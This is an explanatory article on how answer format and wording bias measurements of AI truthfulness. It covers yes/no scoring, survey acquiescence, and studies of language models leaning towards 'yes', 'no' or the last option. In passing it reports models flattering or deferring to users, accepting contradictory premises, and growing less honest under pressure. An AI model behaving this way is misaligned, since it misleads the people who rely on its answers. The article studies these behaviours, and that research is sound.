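# Yes-bias and answer format in tests of AI truthfulness

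## How truthfulness tests ask for answers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent answers to almost any question, and some of them are false. Researchers and developers estimate how often this happens by using truthfulness tests, which are sets of questions whose answers the testers already know. A tester asks the model each question, records the reply, checks it against the facts and reports a percentage.

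Truthfulness tests use three answer formats: yes or no, multiple choice, and free text, where the model answers in its own words. The same model can score differently on the same facts depending on the format.

### Truthfulness, honesty and hallucination rate

Truthfulness is how closely a model's statements match the facts, and honesty is how closely they match what the model takes to be true. For example, the capital of Australia is Canberra, but a model may have learned the common mistake that it is Sydney. If that model answers "Sydney", the answer is untruthful but honest. If it writes "Canberra" to please a user, the answer is truthful but dishonest. A model that takes Canberra to be the capital but writes "Sydney" because a user wants a brochure making that claim is both untruthful and dishonest.

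Some philosophers want a wider notion of honesty. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) tie honesty to whether an act gives other people reason for trust. They borrow the case of a woman whose boyfriend asks if she has seen her ex this week. She truthfully replies that the ex has been ill for two weeks, but leaves out that she and the ex had a date the night before. Tests of AI models mostly use the narrower sense. For instance, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) counts only explicit falsehoods, not omissions.

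Honesty is harder to test than truthfulness because a tester can look up the facts but not the model's beliefs. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that these beliefs may be hidden even from the developer. Ren and colleagues therefore count an answer as a belief if the model gives it consistently when nobody is pressing it to lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60).

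Hallucination rate is the share of answers that assert something false or unsupported. It doesn't measure honesty, because "Sydney" counts the same whether the model is mistaken or lying. The rate also means little unless the tester states the denominator. For example, a model might get 60 of 100 questions right, get 30 wrong and decline to answer 10. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) divides wrong answers by all questions, which gives 30%. Dividing by attempted questions gives 33%. *MedMemoryBench* (2026) divides by incorrect responses, which gives 75% if the 10 refusals count as incorrect.

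The numerator varies too. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) defines a hallucination as any answer given when the model should have abstained. A model that says "Canberra" without the evidence the test requires would be hallucinating, even though the answer is correct.

### One fact in three formats

A tester who wants to know whether a model knows Australia's capital could ask in any of these ways:

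| Format | Question | Chance that a blind guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Is Canberra the capital of Australia? | 1 in 2 |
| Multiple choice | Which city is the capital of Australia? (A) Sydney (B) Canberra (C) Melbourne (D) Perth | 1 in 4 |
| Free text | What is the capital of Australia? | Close to zero |

A yes/no question supplies a candidate answer, and the model only has to accept or reject it. Answering "yes" to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" does not show that the model could have named Canberra unaided. A model that would name Melbourne as the capital still gets full credit for answering "no" to "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?"

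Multiple choice lets a model compare answers and eliminate wrong ones. If a question lists four cities as possible capitals of Australia, a model that doesn't know the answer but can rule out Sydney and Melbourne has a one in two chance of guessing Canberra. A listed option can also bring to mind an answer that the model would not otherwise have considered, as it does with people. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll on which issue had mattered most to voters in the 2008 US presidential election. In that poll, 58% of people chose the economy when it was listed, compared with 35% who named it when they had to come up with an issue themselves. The poll asked for opinions, so neither figure is the correct one, but listing options can also change the answers on a test of knowledge.

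Free-text questions give no list of answers to choose from, so guessing gains a model almost nothing. They also let the model abstain with "I don't know", which closed formats allow only if the tester offers it as an answer. Testers then have to decide how to score an abstention. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that replied "No comment" to everything would therefore be perfectly truthful, so the benchmark scores informativeness separately. Free text is also harder to grade, because a person or another model has to decide whether an answer such as "Canberra, though Sydney was the seat of government at first" is right, wrong or partly right.

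### Counting yes and no answers

Yes/no tests are the easiest to score. Every answer falls into one of four cells:

| | Model answers yes | Model answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Statement is true | True positive (TP), or hit | False negative (FN), or miss |
| Statement is false | False positive (FP), or false alarm | True negative (TN), or correct rejection |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

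- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right: (TP + TN) / all.
- Precision is the share of its yes answers that are right: TP / (TP + FP).
- Recall, which is the same thing as the hit rate, is the share of true statements to which it says yes: TP / (TP + FN).
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).
- The yes-rate is the share of all questions answered yes: (TP + FP) / all.
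- The false-alarm rate is the share of false statements answered yes: FP / (FP + TN).

Now take a "model" that says yes to everything without reading the question, and give it three sets of 100 statements:

| Set | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 true, 50 false | 50% | 50% | 100% | 66.7% | 100% |
| All true | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Undefined |
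| All false | 0% | 0% | Undefined | 0% | 100% |

A model that answers "true" to every statement gets 100% accuracy on the all-true set and 0% on the all-false set. If a fraction p of the statements are true, its accuracy is p and its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). Both scores depend only on p, so they don't measure how well the model can tell true statements from false ones.

F1 is a common headline figure, but it leaves out correct rejections of false statements, so a lean towards no lowers it far more than a lean towards yes. On a set where half the statements are true, a program that always answers yes has an F1 of 66.7%. A model that favours neither answer and gets 60% of each kind of statement right has a lower F1, 60%, even though it is more accurate. A program that always answers no has the same 50% accuracy as the one that always answers yes, but its F1 is zero.

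Accuracy is fairer when half the statements are true, but it doesn't show whether a model favors yes or no. A model with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 50% is right 70% of the time, and so is a model with a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, but the first says yes to 70% of the questions and the second to 30%. Some tests therefore also report the yes-rate, including POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in an image. Reporting both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate is more informative. When the two are equal, as they are for a program that always says yes, the answers do not separate true statements from false ones. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, converts the two rates into sensitivity (d′), how well a model tells true from false, and criterion (c), how much evidence it needs before it says yes.

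### Acquiescence in surveys of people

Long before anyone tested a chatbot, survey researchers had identified a tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts, which they call acquiescence. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, reviewed decades of evidence for it. Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, while 42% disagreed with its opposite. Across seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, and 10% disagreed with both. In eight others, the share who agreed with a statement was 14 percentage points higher than the share who picked the same view when they had to choose between two. Krosnick put the average effect at about 10% and found it comparable in true/false and yes/no questions. The effect also appears in factual questions, which people answer correctly more often when the right answer is yes.

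It is less clear why people acquiesce. Psychologists have mostly attributed it to personality, since some people are generally agreeable. Sociologists have attributed it to status, with respondents deferring to an interviewer who seems to rank above them. Krosnick favours a third explanation, "satisficing", which means settling for an answer that is good enough. Most people look first for reasons to agree, and a tired or unmotivated person stops before considering reasons to disagree. In the extreme case, the person agrees out of politeness without considering the statement at all. The evidence fits this account best. Acquiescence is more common when questions are hard, when people are tired and when the researcher has encouraged guessing, whereas studies of social status are split about evenly. However, people who care less about a topic do not acquiesce more, which does not fit the satisficing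 account.

People can also say yes too often without meaning to agree with the questioner. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed a survey of 11,114 US adults who had signed themselves up for online polls. Seven percent said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, and 10% of the sample claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Mercer attributes such answers largely to people who want the reward for finishing and don't try to answer truthfully. These respondents have a yes-bias, meaning they say yes more often than the facts warrant, but nothing suggests that they are deferring to the questioner.

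Survey designers have two main remedies for yes-bias. One is balanced wording, in which half the respondents see a statement and half see its negation. *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (Hill and Roberts, 2023) used this method for 53 questions in the United States and China. The original wording produced the higher estimate of belief for 52 of them. One of the larger gaps was on whether the FBI director had alerted Congress to new Hillary Clinton emails in October 2016. Estimated belief was 64% with the original wording and 22% with the negated wording.

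To correct for acquiescence, Hill and Roberts assume that it raises the estimate from the original wording by some amount δ and lowers the estimate from the other wording by the same amount. The corrected belief rate is then the average of the two estimates, and δ is half the gap between them. For the FBI question, that gives a belief rate of 43% and a δ of 21 points. Hill and Roberts had not tested whether the bias is equally strong in both versions, and they advise researchers to publish the two results separately as well.

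The other remedy is forced choice, such as asking "Is the weather good or bad?" instead of "Is the weather good?" Pew Research Center recommends this format over agree/disagree questions. It removes the option of simply agreeing, but the order of the choices can bias answers. People reading a list tend to pick options near the top, while people hearing one tend to pick those near the end. Pew randomizes the order of many of its lists, which spreads this bias evenly over the options but doesn't remove it.

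### From wording to score

A tester of AI models faces the same choices as a survey designer, plus some others. These choices arise in five steps: wording the question, setting the options, reading an answer off the model's output (the readout), grading that answer, and turning the grades into a score.

Wording alone can change the result substantially. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, put 3,394 English questions about legal texts to OpenAI's GPT-4o in several forms. The model chose the first-listed answer 63% of the time when the prompt named both possible answers, but said yes only 37% of the time when asked about that answer alone as a yes/no question. Rewording a question within a single format can also change the result. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) examines questions that a model gets right under some equivalent phrasings and wrong under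 others. For the median such question, a Gemma model was right on 17% of the phrasings and a Llama model on 13%, so a test that used only one phrasing would probably have recorded that the model didn't know the answer.

The options set the difficulty. With Oslo, Lima and Cairo as the wrong answers, the question about Australia's capital would test very little.

Recording a model's answer is nearly a clerical task when the model replies with a bare "yes" or "no", as models did in 99.4% of Braun's yes/no trials. Many evaluators instead compare the probability that the model assigns to "yes" as its next word with the probability it assigns to "no". Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, did this for 16 models on two question sets, each with "yes" as the correct answer to half the questions and "no" to the other half. They then tried two ways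 of adjusting the comparison for a model's general preference for one word. With no change to the models or questions, these adjustments changed mean accuracy by between −13% and +7% of its starting value, depending on the adjustment, the question set and the prompt.

Using a judge model to grade answers adds its own errors. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 of their examples by hand, and their automated pipeline matched 86.4% of the hand labels.

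A test scored by the percentage of correct answers gives no credit for abstaining, so a model loses nothing by guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) instead uses an index from −100 to 100 that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts abstentions as zero. This kind of scoring can separate models that otherwise tie. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about named entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave acceptable answers to 38.80% of the questions. Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and abstained on most of the rest, while Gemma hallucinated on 58.67% and seldom abstained. Subtracting the hallucinated answers from the acceptable ones would put Llama at about 9 and Gemma at about −20.

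## Whether text models lean towards yes or no

Because language models learn from text that people wrote, they might be expected to say yes too often, as survey respondents do. Some researchers found too many yes answers, others found too many noes, and some models switched from one to the other when the questions changed. Much of this disagreement comes from the wording of the questions and the baseline each researcher used.

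### A lean towards no on legal texts

Braun looked for acquiescence but reported a lean towards no. He gave five models nine classification tasks on legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish, with about 7,600 items in all. He put each item to each model in five phrasings. The neutral phrasing offered two named answers, such as "Valid" and "Void" for the question "What kind of clause is this?" The other four were yes/no questions. For the same example, one asked whether the clause is valid, and the other three asked "do you agree", "don't you agree" or "do you disagree" that it is valid.

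In English, all five models gave answers on the "no" side to the plain question more often than they chose the matching options in the neutral form. The increase ranged from 31% (Llama-3.3-70B) to 203% (Mistral-Small-24B). Human acquiescence would have produced more "yes" answers instead. By Braun's count, "no" also rose in four of the five models when the question was "Do you disagree?", where "no" means agreement. Braun concluded that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means.

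Those increases are relative to the neutral form, which was itself lopsided. The first-named option was correct for 49% of the English items, but the models chose it for between 52% and 88% of them. Braun's counts for the 3,394 English items work out as follows:

| Model | Chose first option, neutral form | Yes to plain question | Yes to "do you agree" | Yes to "don't you agree" | Yes to "do you disagree" |
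|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 75% | 59% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 49% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 80% | 53% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 42% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 47% | 57% |
| *Correct share* | *49%* | *49%* | *49%* | *49%* | *51%* |

Two models said yes too often on the plain question, judged against the facts, and three said no too often. On "do you disagree", all five said yes too often, which does not fit a general preference for "no". Braun found an increase in "no" answers to this question by comparing them with choices of the second option in the neutral form, but "no" to "do you disagree" corresponds to the first option. In all five models, "no" answers were less common than choices of the first option.

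One task produced nearly all of the lean towards no. The task is to decide whether a contract clause caps a party's liability. It makes up 1,246 of the English items, and half of those clauses do contain a cap. When the choices were "Cap" and "Uncapped", GPT-4o answered "Cap" 98% of the time. When asked whether the clause specifies a cap, it answered yes for only 17% of the items, and 209 of those 214 answers were right. Its accuracy was 52% with the first format and 66% with the second. Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Small-24B also rarely answered yes on this task. On the other six English tasks combined, the three models answered yes for 48% to 50% of the items, and yes was correct for 49%. They seem to have leaned towards no only when asked whether a clause specifies a liability cap.

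Braun's counts also allow the balanced-wording check from survey research. A consistent model that agrees with 40% of statements should disagree with the other 60%, so its yes-rates for "do you agree" and "do you disagree" should add up to 100%. In English, they add up to between 120% and 130% for four models and 98% for GPT-4o. The sum is above 100% for all five models in Polish and for two in German. Under the correction Hill and Roberts applied to surveys, the English excess corresponds to acquiescence of 10 to 15 percentage points in those four models, within the range Krosnick reported for people.

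Some of that excess may come from misreading the question. In the definition-spotting task, Gemma answered yes to "Do you disagree that the sentence is defining a term?" for 76% of the definitions and 36% of the other sentences, as would be expected if it had read "disagree" as "agree". That mistake cannot explain the answers of Llama-3.3-70B, which answered yes to 38% of the "agree" questions and 92% of the "disagree" questions.

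The lean towards "no" could also be a lean towards the last option, because every yes/no prompt in the study ended by telling the model to answer "Yes" or "No", in that order. The neutral form had a fixed order too, but there the models favoured the option named first, so position could explain the lean towards "no" only if it worked differently in the two forms. Separating the effect of the word from that of its position requires a design that varies both, such as the one in Huang (2026), *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*.

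### The share of true items

The German and Polish results show how much a measured bias depends on the question set. GPT-4o said yes to 37% of the items in German, 37% in English and 31% in Polish. Yes was the correct answer for 5% of the German items, 49% of the English and 68% of the Polish. The model therefore had a large yes-bias in German and a large no-bias in Polish, although its yes-rate was similar in both. The tasks differed as well as the languages, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of language. Braun found no clear pattern in either language. Switching from the neutral form to a yes/no question made three of the five models choose the "no" side more often in German, and four of the five in Polish.

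Bhatt and Ivanova avoided the problem by balancing their two question sets. One set has 2,100 questions on general knowledge, built in pairs such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?" and "Does a trolley bask in the sun?" The other has 2,056 questions that each follow a sentence of context. For example, a model reads that Chao is making Yan's job easier and must say whether Chao is helping Yan.

They measured the lean as the number of yes answers minus the number of no answers, divided by the number of questions. The score runs from −1 (always no) to +1 (always yes), and a score of 0.2 means that the model said yes 60% of the time. The 16 models came from four open families: Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo. Within a family, all four models leaned the same way on a given question set and prompt, but the direction was not stable:

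- With no instructions, all four families leaned towards yes on the general-knowledge set.
- On the context set, also without instructions, MPT, Qwen and OLMo leaned towards no.
- When the prompt added a line of instruction and two solved examples, one with each answer, MPT switched to no on the general-knowledge set and Falcon switched to no on the context set.

The solved examples reduced the lean in every family except MPT. Instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, also reduced it. Each family included two pairs of models that differed only in this training. The average reduction was between 0.04 and 0.17, depending on the question set and prompt. A reduction of 0.16 moves the yes-rate by 8 percentage points.

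### Phrases that invite agreement

Unlike the questions about iguanas, those in other studies hint at what the questioner believes. *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was the first to test specifically for acquiescence in language models. It rewrote 176 two-option survey questions with phrases such as "wouldn't you say". Answers from models of the GPT-3 and Llama 2 generation changed with the wording, but in no consistent direction. Braun suspected that the phrases themselves had added noise, since it is not always clear whether "yes" to a negative question signals agreement.

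Later results are more consistent. In Braun's English data, "don't you agree" raised the yes-rate by 5 to 16 points over the plain question in all five models. A bare "do you agree" raised it by 1 to 8 points. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, likewise found that many open and commercial models answer yes more often when a question contains an agreement-seeking phrase. So these phrases can push models towards yes even when they answer yes too rarely overall.

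Takayama and colleagues also replaced words with their antonyms, which caused the models particular trouble. The correct answer to "Is lead heavier than water?" is yes, and replacing "heavier" with "lighter" makes it no. A model that gives the same answer to both versions gets one wrong. If a test used only one version, a correct answer could come from either knowledge or a lean towards that answer.

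Neither Braun nor Bhatt and Ivanova tested a model released after January 2025, and newer models can react to leading questions in the opposite way. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested 106 models released over about four years on 20 everyday decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. One prompt was "Is Luna the better choice?" and another was "Luna is the better choice, right?" Each model also answered the same questions about Willow, so any preference between the names cancelled out.

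Adding "right?" raised agreement slightly in the oldest models and lowered it in many of the newer ones. Agreement rose by 4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo but fell by 28 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and it rose by 7 for Claude 3 Haiku but fell by 39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Of the six model families that Parikh followed over time, all but DeepSeek moved in this direction.

As with Braun's study, the result depends on the neutral question. Parikh repeated the experiment with two other wordings:

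| Neutral question | Average yes-rate | Average effect of "right?" | Models with a significant fall / rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | −7.1 points | 35 / 8 |
| The same, after naming both Luna and Willow | 31% | −1.4 points | 14 / 12 |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | −17.0 points | 81 / 0 |

A researcher who used only the last wording would conclude that models of every generation resist leading questions, but the same models look evenly divided when the prompt includes both names. The newer models also still deferred to users. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. Changing "right?" to "maybe?" raised agreement in 103. Parikh's questions have no correct answers, and a "no" could be a refusal to choose, so these figures measure agreement, not error.

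Even harmless rewording can change a model's verdict. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested 15 models on 138 scenarios about the ordinary meaning of words, using nine versions of the question. Some versions reversed the order of the answers or added a negation. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model reached each verdict at least once. Some such changes are random, because models often answer the same prompt differently when asked again. *BiAxisBias* (2026) tested eight models on 40 statements. Their answers differed 7.0% of the time between two equivalent ways of asking about agreement, and 4.2% of the time when an identical question was repeated. This random variation mostly cancels out in a yes-rate based on thousands of answers, but it can account for much of the inconsistency on single questions.

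### Truth-bias in judging other people's statements

A model can also lean towards accepting what it reads without using the word "yes". Psychologists who study lying use the term truth-bias for the tendency to believe that others are being honest, and measure it as the share of messages judged truthful. If half the messages are lies, an unbiased judge would call 50% of them truthful. Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, found shares of 59% to 64% for people and 67% to 99% for the models of the time. The people were hardly better than chance at spotting lies.

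Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn’t Enough*, repeated the test on eight newer models with 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. One prompt simply asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth. Another raised the possibility of deception, and a third stated that half the texts were deceptive. Six of the models form pairs from the same company, one of which is a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. These are the shares of reviews that they judged truthful:

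| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt that mentions deception | Prompt that gives the 50% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.5% | 93.0% | 85.0% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 57.5% | 49.5% | 56.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.5% | 65.5% | 55.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 66.5% | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.0% | 53.5% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 92.5% | 69.0% | 74.5% |

With the neutral prompt, GPT-4.1 accepted 99% of the genuine reviews and 90% of the fakes, so it hardly separated them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from believing too many reviews to believing too few when the prompt mentioned deception. Barkett and colleagues emphasise that the reasoning models had a lower average truth-bias than the others (59% against 71%), and suggest that working in steps interrupts a default towards belief. But in the DeepSeek pair, the reasoning model had the higher truth-bias on every prompt,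 so reasoning alone does not reliably reduce it. All three prompts also named the truthful option last, so a preference for the last option could account for part of the truth-bias, as with Braun's "no".

Which way a model leans also depends on the material it judges. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies with Gemini 1.5 Flash. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*, the model had a truth-bias of 71.7% when people described their feelings about friends, but leaned towards "lie" when it judged interrogations about cheating.

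### Going along with contradictory problems

*The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 ICLR study, applies the term "yes-bias" to more than yes or no answers. It tests whether models go along with self-contradictory maths problems, made with an adapted version of iGSM, a generator of synthetic maths exercises. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning went along with the contradiction in 36.03% of samples. The figure is 70.24% if the denominator excludes samples where the model was not competent enough for the problem.

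When a model accepts a premise it should have rejected, the error is closer to acquiescence than to a preference for the word "yes". The model may not be trying to please the user. Nearly every textbook exercise has a solution, so a model trained on such exercises may try to produce one even when none exists.

### Where the lean comes from

Bhatt and Ivanova compared the social explanation of yes-bias in people with a simpler one, that people hear "yes" more often than "no", so it becomes a default. They tested language models to try to tell the two apart, since models learn from the statistics of text and have no social life. If word frequency were enough to produce a yes-bias, models should have one. The models leaned in both directions, so Bhatt and Ivanova concluded that the human bias is mainly social. The argument has a gap, because the written text that models learn from differs from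 the speech that a child hears.

Word frequency at best partly explains the models' lean towards "yes" or "no". A model that had only learned to prefer a common word should prefer it on every question set, but three of the four model families leaned towards "yes" on one set and "no" on the other. Bhatt and Ivanova also measured how strongly each model preferred "yes" or "no" when given no question, and subtracted that preference from its answers. This should have removed the lean if the preference were its only cause, but on average the lean reversed in three of the four combinations of question set and prompt, and shrank by about half in the other.

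Some models do have habits tied to particular words, however. Parikh repeated the cat-name experiment with the letters A and B standing for yes and no. The tendency of some models to agree more after "right?" then mostly disappeared, falling from +32 points to +4 in MythoMax and from +24 to +6 in Phi-4. Their apparent agreement with the user was largely a habit of saying "yes". Of the 49 models with a clear negative effect, 48 kept it when they answered in letters, so the resistance of newer models was not a habit of saying "no". Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, studied models that say no too often and found that the format of the prompt influenced them more than the meaning of the negative answer.

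The social explanation has a counterpart in chatbot training. After a model has learned from text, developers often train it further on people's preferences between answers, which may reward agreeing with the user. Parikh tested four open models before and after this later training. The effect of "I've settled on Luna" grew in all four, for example from +19 to +36 points in OLMo 3.1 32B and from +2 to +24 in Tulu 3 8B. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* also found that training on human feedback makes models more likely to go along with errors. However, OLMo already showed the effect before the later training, and Takayama and colleagues traced part of the effect of wording to the initial training on text.

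Training for approval does not explain the leans towards yes or no on plain factual questions. Those questions give the model no opinion to agree with, and Bhatt and Ivanova found that instruction tuning made the leans smaller. It also does not explain why newer models resist questions ending in "right?". Developers may have used such questions to train them against flattery, but none of the four open models showed the resistance at any stage of training, so Parikh could not identify the cause.

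Neither explanation accounts for leans that depend on the subject. GPT-4o answered yes far too rarely when asked whether a clause capped liability, yet had almost no lean on the other English tasks taken together. In signal detection terms, its criterion for answering yes was higher for liability caps than for the other questions. A single yes-bias figure averages over such differences, so it depends on the mix of questions.

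## Separating the answer word, its position and the verdict

Suppose a prompt ends with "answer yes or no", and a model answers "no" too often. The model could be biased towards a verdict (rejecting whatever the question proposes), a word (writing "no"), or a position (picking the answer printed last). All three biases produce the same reply in this format, so repeating the question cannot distinguish them.

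A tester can average out a preference for a word or a position by changing the labels or the order, but an inclination to reject would carry over to any format in which the model has to accept or reject a claim.

### The moral yes-no bias

The most thorough attempt to separate the effects of the answer word, its position and the verdict used moral dilemmas. It built on a finding by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Models, unlike people, tended to answer "no" to a dilemma even when it was reworded so that "no" meant the opposite decision.

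*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four experiments. The first compared 285 people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 on problems such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The second used rewritten dilemmas and 474 new participants, and the third used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. The models leaned towards "no" in all three of these experiments. They also preferred doing nothing to acting, which is a separate bias because "no" can mean either acting or doing nothing, depending on the question.

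In their fourth experiment, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the bias towards "no". A version of Llama 3.1 trained for chat showed the bias, but the version without that training did not. Nor did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. They concluded that chat training had introduced the bias. On factual questions, however, Bhatt and Ivanova found that instruction tuning reduced models' biases on average, so the effect of this training may depend on the subject or the model.

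### Crossing wording, order and labels

Huang examined what the lean towards "no" consists of. The study put 20 dilemmas, 19 of them word for word from Cheung and colleagues, to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Several models ran at more than one reasoning setting, which made 23 configurations. There were 1,353,104 trials, each in a fresh conversation. The main results leave out two dilemmas about a vet, which some models refused to answer.

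The core of the design asks about the same action in four ways. The question is either "Do you approve?" or "Do you oppose?", and the prompt prints either "yes" or "no" first. Let p₊ be the probability that the model's answer favours the action when the question says "approve", so that "yes" favours it. Let p₋ be the probability that the answer favours the action when the question says "oppose", so that "no" favours it. Then:

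- The stance is z = p₊ + p₋ − 1. It runs from −1 (always against the action) to +1 (always for it).
- The pull is b = p₊ − p₋. It runs from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes"), and it is zero if the model gives the same verdict under both verbs.

Because p₋ is one minus the yes-rate for "oppose", b also equals twice the average yes-rate minus one, which is the lean score Bhatt and Ivanova used.

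Here is an example with invented numbers, for a model deciding whether to pay a ransom:

| Printed order | Yes to "approve" | Yes to "oppose" | p₊ | p₋ | z | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes first | 30% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.90 | +0.20 | −0.60 |
| No first | 50% | 30% | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 | −0.20 |

The model's stance is slightly in favour of paying, and it is the same in both orders. A tester who asked only "Do you approve? Answer yes or no" would see 30% yes and wrongly conclude that the model is against paying.

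The pull does change with the order, and this allows a tester to split it:

- Word term = (b with yes first + b with no first) / 2 = (−0.60 − 0.20) / 2 = −0.40
- Position term = (b with yes first − b with no first) / 2 = (−0.60 + 0.20) / 2 = −0.20

The word and position terms add up to −0.60, which is the pull in the usual order, with "yes" first. A negative word term means a pull towards "no", and a negative position term means a pull towards the last option.

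The word term still mixes the effect of the word "no" with that of the negative verdict. To separate them, Huang told the models to answer with a letter, for example A for yes and B for no. This part of the design varied the verb, the meaning of the letters and the printed order, giving eight combinations. The verdict pull is twice the share of affirmative answers, minus one. An answer is affirmative if it means yes to whatever the question asked. A positive value resembles acquiescence because the model says yes both when asked whether it approves and when asked whether it opposes.

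In the ransom example, suppose the model gave affirmative answers half the time when it answered with letters. Its verdict pull would be zero, and the −0.40 would come entirely from the word. If it gave affirmative answers only 30% of the time, the verdict pull would be −0.40, and none of it would come from the word. The method doesn't fully separate the two effects, because the instructions still print "yes" and "no" beside the letters.

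### Two opposite patterns

Eight of the ten models could run with reasoning switched off. Their results in that setting were as follows, with some rounding in the sums:

| Model | Pull, yes first | Word term | Position term | Verdict pull, A/B letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
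| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest pull, at −0.91, which means it said yes about 5% of the time, although half the questions asked whether it approved and half whether it opposed. Printing "no" first raised its yes rate to about 26%. When it answered in letters, it chose B about 70% of the time, but its verdict pull almost vanished, so it does not seem to have been inclined to reject things. The letter results come from only 11 dilemmas, because many of its replies did not follow the required format.

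GPT-5.6 Luna showed the opposite pattern. Its pull in the yes/no format was so small that the 95% interval included zero, and an ordinary test would have found no bias. When the answer options were letters, it gave the affirmative answer about 71% of the time. Huang found nearly the same pull with the numerals 1 and 2 (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39). If the pulls add up, a tendency to affirm and a tendency to avoid the word "yes" cancelled out in the yes/no format.

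Luna's hidden pull towards the affirmative verdict, however, depends on how the tester reverses the question. Swapping "approve" for "oppose" changes one word, whereas Cheung and colleagues recast the whole question to ask about the opposite action. When Huang did the same for three models, Luna's verdict pull fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with letters, from +0.39 to +0.13 with signs and from +0.38 to +0.07 with numerals, and all three new intervals included zero. Its word term moved from −0.03 to −0.29. The Claude models' lean towards "no" became stronger, reaching −0.96 in Sonnet 4.5 and −0.94 in Haiku 4.5. The evidence that these two models favour the word "no" is therefore firmer than the evidence that Luna favours the affirmative verdict.

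One objection is that "approve" and "oppose" are not exact opposites. Someone who is undecided can say no to both without contradiction, and the formula would count this as a pull towards "no". Huang concedes that yes/no data cannot fully rule this out, but cites GPT-5.4 mini as evidence against it. Huang counts 17 of the 18 dilemmas as near-ties for GPT-5.4 mini, and all 18 for Sonnet 4.5. If near-ties were enough to cause the pull, both models should have had a large one, but GPT-5.4 mini had almost none.

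The conclusion also depended on which models were tested. In Huang's initial panel of seven configurations of commercial models, the verdict pulls with A/B letters were all close to zero, which suggested that the pull generally follows the printed label and not the verdict. The larger panel has clear exceptions, some of which depend on the labels. Sonnet 5's verdict pull, for example, was +0.26 with letters and −0.10 with plus and minus signs.

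### Susceptibility and decisiveness

The average pull depends on the dilemmas as well as the model. If a model is certain about an action, it will give the same verdict under any wording, so a set full of such dilemmas will make it look unbiased. Huang therefore fitted a curve that relates the pull to how strongly the model favors one verdict on each dilemma.

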